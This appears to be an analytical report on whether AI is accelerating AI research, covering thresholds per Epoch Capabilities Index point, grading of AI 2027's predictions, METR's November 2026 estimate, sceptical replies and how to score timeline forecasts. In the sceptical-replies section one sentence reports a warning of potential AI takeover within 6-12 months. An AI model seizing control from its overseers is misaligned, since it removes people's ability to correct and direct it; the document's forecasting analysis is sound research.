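AI can double the pace of progress without being able to keep accelerating it unaided. Anthropic's compute and staff were growing while METR measured its progress. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September how strong AI's contribution would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without that growth. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

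return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research corresponds to r. Research effort combines human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of one.

The last quantity comes from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. When compute rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e), the index rises by roughly 6.5 points. This is about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the condition becomes

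1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1

The gain in research effort per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Suppose better algorithms raise efficiency by 15%, which adds one ECI point. If the new model raises research effort by 15%, that extra effort eventually raises efficiency by another 15%, and the next round is as large as the last. With a smaller gain in effort, each round is smaller than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so to pass this test, it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

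For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the average gain in uplift per point so far. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear uplift. If uplift rose from 1 to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff, each point raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, uplift would have reached about ninefold.

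The 9% is probably too high. Staff are likely to overestimate their uplift, and research effort rises by less than labour does because it also depends on compute. If effort rises with the square root of labour, a fourfold uplift only doubles effort, and the gain is about 4% per point. The calculation also combines the uplift reported for Mythos Preview with a different model's score.

However, an average gain per ECI point doesn't show whether the gain is rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's report that each point has recently added more to software research than earlier points did.

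Figures published since September allow a rough update. Staff put their labour uplift at about 4 in April and 12 by early November. Anthropic's models gained about 17 points in those seven months, at a rate of 29 points a year, so each point raised labour uplift by about 7%.

Estimates of the pace give a similar answer. Lifland and colleagues consider an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. Under the assumptions behind the table above, this implies that labour uplift rose from 2 to 5.8 while the index rose by about 14.5 points, or 8% per point. Allowing for the harder ideas raises this to about 11%, which is below 15% but above the roughly 4% per point that an uplift of 2 in May would imply for the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. Research effort would have risen by less than labour.

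The threshold is uncertain, mainly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table uses the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list and assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training at small scale | 0.4 | 42% |
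| 2.5-fold | Initial training at the largest scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of development | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, Anthropic may already be close to the threshold. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, because companies now use far more compute to run AI researchers. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold would be about 23%. The threshold would also be higher if new algorithms help less when training compute stops growing, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

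Even above the threshold, only some abilities might accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with work in general. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI getting better and better at optimizing algorithms but not improving equally at tasks that are harder to check. METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so we can't tell from it whether acceleration is narrow or broad.

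### What companies could measure and publish

A company could estimate the gain per ECI point from its own budget. If it divides its spending sensibly, an input's share of the research budget shows how much a 1% increase in that input would add to research. Older studies suggest that one ECI point makes AI labour as useful as about 15–30% more of it would. The gain in research effort per point is then

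gain per point = (0.15 to 0.30) × share of research spending that goes on running AI

Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach 15%. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The studies behind the 15–30% are out of date, so researchers would also have to measure that figure again.

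Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomized trial of the benefit from extra capability, which could measure the gain more directly. A company could, for example, give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. Nobody would have to work without AI, a requirement that made METR's second trial unreliable. The company would have to judge the value of each team's research as well as how fast the team finished its tasks.

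Outsiders also need better data on the other terms in the condition. Compute figures for models trained since 2024 would improve estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Separate figures for researchers, engineers, experiments and data would show how fast research effort is growing. Companies could also report the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how much progress an extra dollar buys when spent on people, on AI or on both.

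Better surveys would be the easiest improvement. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, define the question carefully and survey enough people. It would also prefer to survey managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about whether AI spending pays off. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether their earlier predictions came true.

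Some of this information could help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. But competitors would learn much less from a growth rate or a share of spending than from a training method, and a company could publish these figures several months late. For anything more sensitive, an outside evaluator with access to the data could publish only the resulting gain per ECI point.

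## How the forecasts have fared against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared 15 of *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 with events. Overall, the quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary revision in July 2026 raised that estimate to about 75%.

### Grading AI 2027

For each prediction, the two forecasters estimate a multiplier, which is the real speed of change divided by the speed in the scenario. As a rough example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted speed.

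Results on other measures varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons at 80% success were on schedule or well behind, depending on the baseline. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 timelines model in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph that many readers saw.

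The method of averaging also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo group the predictions into categories and combine those, which gives 58–66%. Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule and has more weight when the predictions aren't grouped. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they are less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

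In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, but it no longer counted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, or the compute predictions for late 2025. The August and February grades are therefore not strictly comparable.

Events can move at less than 100% of the scenario's pace even if its authors judged every step correctly. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. One reader pointed out that this makes the whole scenario too fast, because a step can overrun by far more than it can finish early. If each of ten steps most likely takes two months but takes three on average, the scenario ends after 20 months, while the most likely total is close to 30. Events would then move at about 67% of the scenario's pace.

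One critic noted that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's contribution to software research was only 17% of the level the scenario predicted, and objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Part of the shortfall arose because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start.

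This shortfall matters more than the average. For 2025, the scenario mostly predicts steady growth in compute, revenue and benchmark scores, and someone who expected AI never to speed up research could have made similar predictions. The scenario's eventful 2027 depends on AI speeding up research, which is the part of the forecast that the 2025 grades supported least.

Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. As it predicted, AI agents that could book a trip struggled to find users, while specialized coding agents spread quickly. But OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real lead was no more than about two months. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. China did not appear to have merged its AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of the security that OpenBrain has by then. The scenario was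 close on Chinese models, which were about seven months behind rather than the predicted six.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly all the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Its author described progress as weeks rather than months behind the scenario. But the scenario was only five months old in August, and taking six months to make five months' progress is 83% of the predicted pace.

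In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. By November they thought it probably would.

### The surprise of November 2026

METR's November estimate for Anthropic implied that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Lifland and colleagues compared this figure with forecasts they had published less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

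The estimate was also ahead of *AI 2027*. When the forecasters used their model to roughly reproduce the scenario's course, AI's contribution reached 1.7 around April 2027, five months later, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision.

AI's help with research had therefore gone from one of the slowest measures in August to well ahead of schedule in November. Much of this change could be because the earlier grades used the forecasters' own estimates of uplift, while the November comparison used METR's. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. It puts the overall speed-up at a factor of 1.3 to 3, so if AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up, its own contribution is between 1.2 and 2.4.

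The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) might arrive.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
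| Extend the growing gain in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The research-taste date is July or September, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the parameters. The calculation based on ECI points gives December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate. It gives July if AI contributed almost nothing until a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in 12 months. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

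The extrapolations of taste, uplift and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from AI, and including it would make the dates earlier. The reports of uplift may be exaggerated, in which case the dates should be later. Most of the methods also depend on evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than agreement among the same number of independent methods would be.

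### What the filtered model can show

To get the February 2027 date, the forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with its usual parameter ranges and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate in November 2026. In the median remaining run, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Automation then speeds up research further, so SAR arrives within months.

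When the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

Filtering assumes that the surprise came from the parameters, but the model could be wrong in some other way, or METR's estimate could be too high. Suppose that before November there was a 10% chance of one of these problems, and that the chance of an estimate of 1.7 was 50% with such a problem and 4% without one. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a problem is now 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.036), or 58%. The 10% and the 50% are illustrative, but when a model gives a result such a low probability, a modest prior doubt about the model can outweigh what the surviving runs imply.

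Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in both the model's parameters and its structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level.

Brendan Halstead had already described two possible sources of error in the August update. The team had not revised the model's projections of compute and other inputs since December 2025, and he had since become more optimistic about spending on AI. There were also rumours of a "pretraining overhang", meaning untapped gains from initial training, which could push progress in 2026 above the trend. Higher spending or an overhang could have produced better AI, and so more help with research, sooner than the model projected.

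In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now every forecaster in the group thinks it will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all mental work, will arrive before 2028. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

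This was the group's third revision in 2026 towards earlier dates. The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, so three in the same direction mildly suggests that the earlier ones were too small. But the group had spent 2025 moving its dates later, and Lifland had reason to be cautious. The 2025 timelines model had forecast a superhuman coder for December 2028. Lifland had moved this to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and in August he still thought the later date looked more accurate.

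### Sceptical replies

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Mowshowitz also thought much of the reaction was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went further than the AI Futures Project and warned of a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months.

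Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more detailed case against the revision, after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

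That would weaken METR's attribution but not overturn it. If progress has doubled, dividing out a factor of 1.24 leaves a factor of 1.6 to explain, which is not far below 1.7. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to matter about as much as AI's help, in which case each would contribute a factor of 1.4.

Tadepalli's doubts about labour uplift are harder to answer. An AI-driven pace of about 1.6 requires AI to make each researcher work roughly seven times as fast. If output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a researcher who works seven times as fast is worth 49 ordinary ones. Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, and Tadepalli doubts its staff would accept this.

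OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies that the researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace by 10–12%. But the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and it concerns a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher.

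Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason to doubt that a company's internal AI largely determines how fast it improves. Six months earlier its best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and by November the three were close. If internal AI mattered that much, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, and in Burtsev's model one company's improvements also help the others.

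Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. Someone who thinks AI will lack data from fields outside AI research can accept METR's estimate and still expect that step to take many years, because METR studied only AI research.

A further objection is that Naam found short task horizons in data from OpenAI and Google. Naam's essay considers some possible replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would greatly affect a horizon measured at 80% success, because if one task in six is impossible, even a perfect AI would succeed only 83% of the time.

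In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reported a much smaller gap for internal tasks than Naam, whose ratios begin at 33. AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the difference did not seem to be growing quickly. Greenblatt had made a different mistake, expecting AI's horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI on one kind of work and overestimate it on another in the same year.

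### How other forecasters did

Most forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress, though *AI 2027* somewhat overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own predictions and those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events.

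| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
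| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though its revenue figure was too low. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

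These misses may not be independent. Todd's earlier forecasts were too slow largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who expected it to fade would have been too low on nearly every benchmark. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the errors are mainly about AI's capabilities rather than its economic effects.

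Forecasts for 2025 alone had more mixed results. Respondents to a forecasting survey for that year predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Short-term accuracy may therefore be some evidence of whose long-term views to trust.

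In METR's 2025 pilot survey, experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would accelerate threefold by 2029. The question is still open, but both numbers look low given METR's estimate of a doubling at one company.

Some forecasts have become impossible to score. Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons that long, so we can't use them to determine how far off her original forecast was.

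### Whether any rival has been tested

No rival to *AI 2027* appears to have been tested as a complete account of timelines and takeoff. The AI Futures Model has come closest, because it included dated probabilities that a later estimate could contradict. Those forecasts did badly, but most of the other models have not included predictions precise enough to be contradicted in this way.

Checks of these models have been partial. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted Scott Alexander's review of two older models, Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's compute-centric model. Both were close on spending and the price of computation, but they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold and a 240-fold gain. Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition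 task, on which researchers had already found most of the large improvements. GATE projected that the world would invest a quarter of its output in AI in 2025, which did not happen.

Epoch AI came nearest to a backtest, which checks a model against past data not used to fit it. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had held back. The curves included a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity, but on three of the measures the most accurate was a pair of separate straight lines, which represents a single change in the speed of progress. This is evidence about the shape of the trend, not its cause, because the early stages of a feedback loop could look much the same.

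Kwa doubts that his model can feasibly be backtested, and its equations show why. If AI does 5% of research tasks and the labour exponent is 0.2, research is only 1% faster than without AI. No historical record of algorithmic progress is accurate enough to reveal a 1% difference, so very different assumptions about automation fit the past equally well.

METR's November estimate allows a rough test of Kwa's model. With every parameter at the fast end of the ranges in Kwa's METR note, AI goes from doing 50% of research tasks in January 2026 to about 81% in November, which makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central estimate is that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms and compute each account for half of progress, that requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.4 times as fast, which is outside the model's range. The AI Futures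 Model assigned METR's central estimate a small probability. The low end of METR's range requires a speedup in algorithmic progress of only about 1.5, which is within the range of Kwa's model, so the result of the test depends on how far one trusts METR's estimate.

Models that give a condition for an explosion, but no date, are much harder to score. In Eth and Davidson's model, for example, an explosion occurs if AI can do all AI research and r is above one. If none has happened by 2035, r may be too low, or AI may still be unable to do some of the research. If progress does accelerate, growth in compute may be the cause. The model is compatible with all these outcomes, and most published ranges for r include values both above and below one.

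Such models can still predict the quantities their conclusions depend on. Tadepalli could forecast how fast AI's efficiency will improve over the next two years, and Cunningham and colleagues could forecast the gain in research effort from each ECI point. A model could also predict how progress would respond to a change in its inputs. Whitfill and colleagues expect growth in time horizons to halve if compute growth halves, whereas a software intelligence explosion would continue despite the slowdown. A real slowdown in compute growth would help to show which prediction is right.

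### A fair test

A fair test would ask every modeller the same questions. The AC and SAR milestones are hard to use directly, because they depend on what a company would prefer in a situation it never faces. As a substitute, based on OpenAI's survey, a company could ask its managers every year what share of their engineers or researchers they would give up to keep using AI. For engineers, an answer of 100% is close to the definition of an Automated Coder. The question would have to compare current AI with no AI, rather than with an older model. Other shared questions could cover AI's contribution to the pace of progress, growth in algorithmic efficiency and growth in GDP, so that the test could include models of the wider economy.

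To be scored, the forecasts would have to be probabilities for stated dates. One method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

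One event is weak evidence about which model is better, since something with a 4% chance happens one time in 25. Twenty questions about the same trend would add little evidence, because they would tend to turn out the same way. A comparison should therefore use questions that cover several years, include messy work as well as benchmarks, and concentrate on points where the models' forecasts differ.

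Scenario writers could make their forecasts testable in the same way by stating how likely each event is by each date. Those probabilities would also prevent the confusion between most likely years and medians that the AI Futures Project found in newspaper coverage of its work.

Each modeller should run the model twice, first with projected compute and staff and later with the actual figures. If the second run is accurate and the first is not, the equations may be sound and the projections wrong. This would distinguish a mistake like the 30% rate of algorithmic progress from a mistake about how automation affects research. An outside grader should also fix the list of questions in advance, so that nobody can drop a prediction between gradings.

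Scoring the forecasts also requires an agreed rule for deliberate pauses. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but AI companies paused or delayed some of their work in late 2026. Without such a rule, a forecaster could blame almost any missed date on a pause.

The simplest rule would extend a deadline by the length of any announced halt to frontier training. That is probably too generous, because research on algorithms can continue while training stops. A more accurate rule would put the pause into each model as a temporary fall in training compute and calculate the delay. The AI Futures Model can already do this, because its August version simulates the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effect of policies that slow the frontier. Most of the other models would need a similar addition before they could be included in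 the test.
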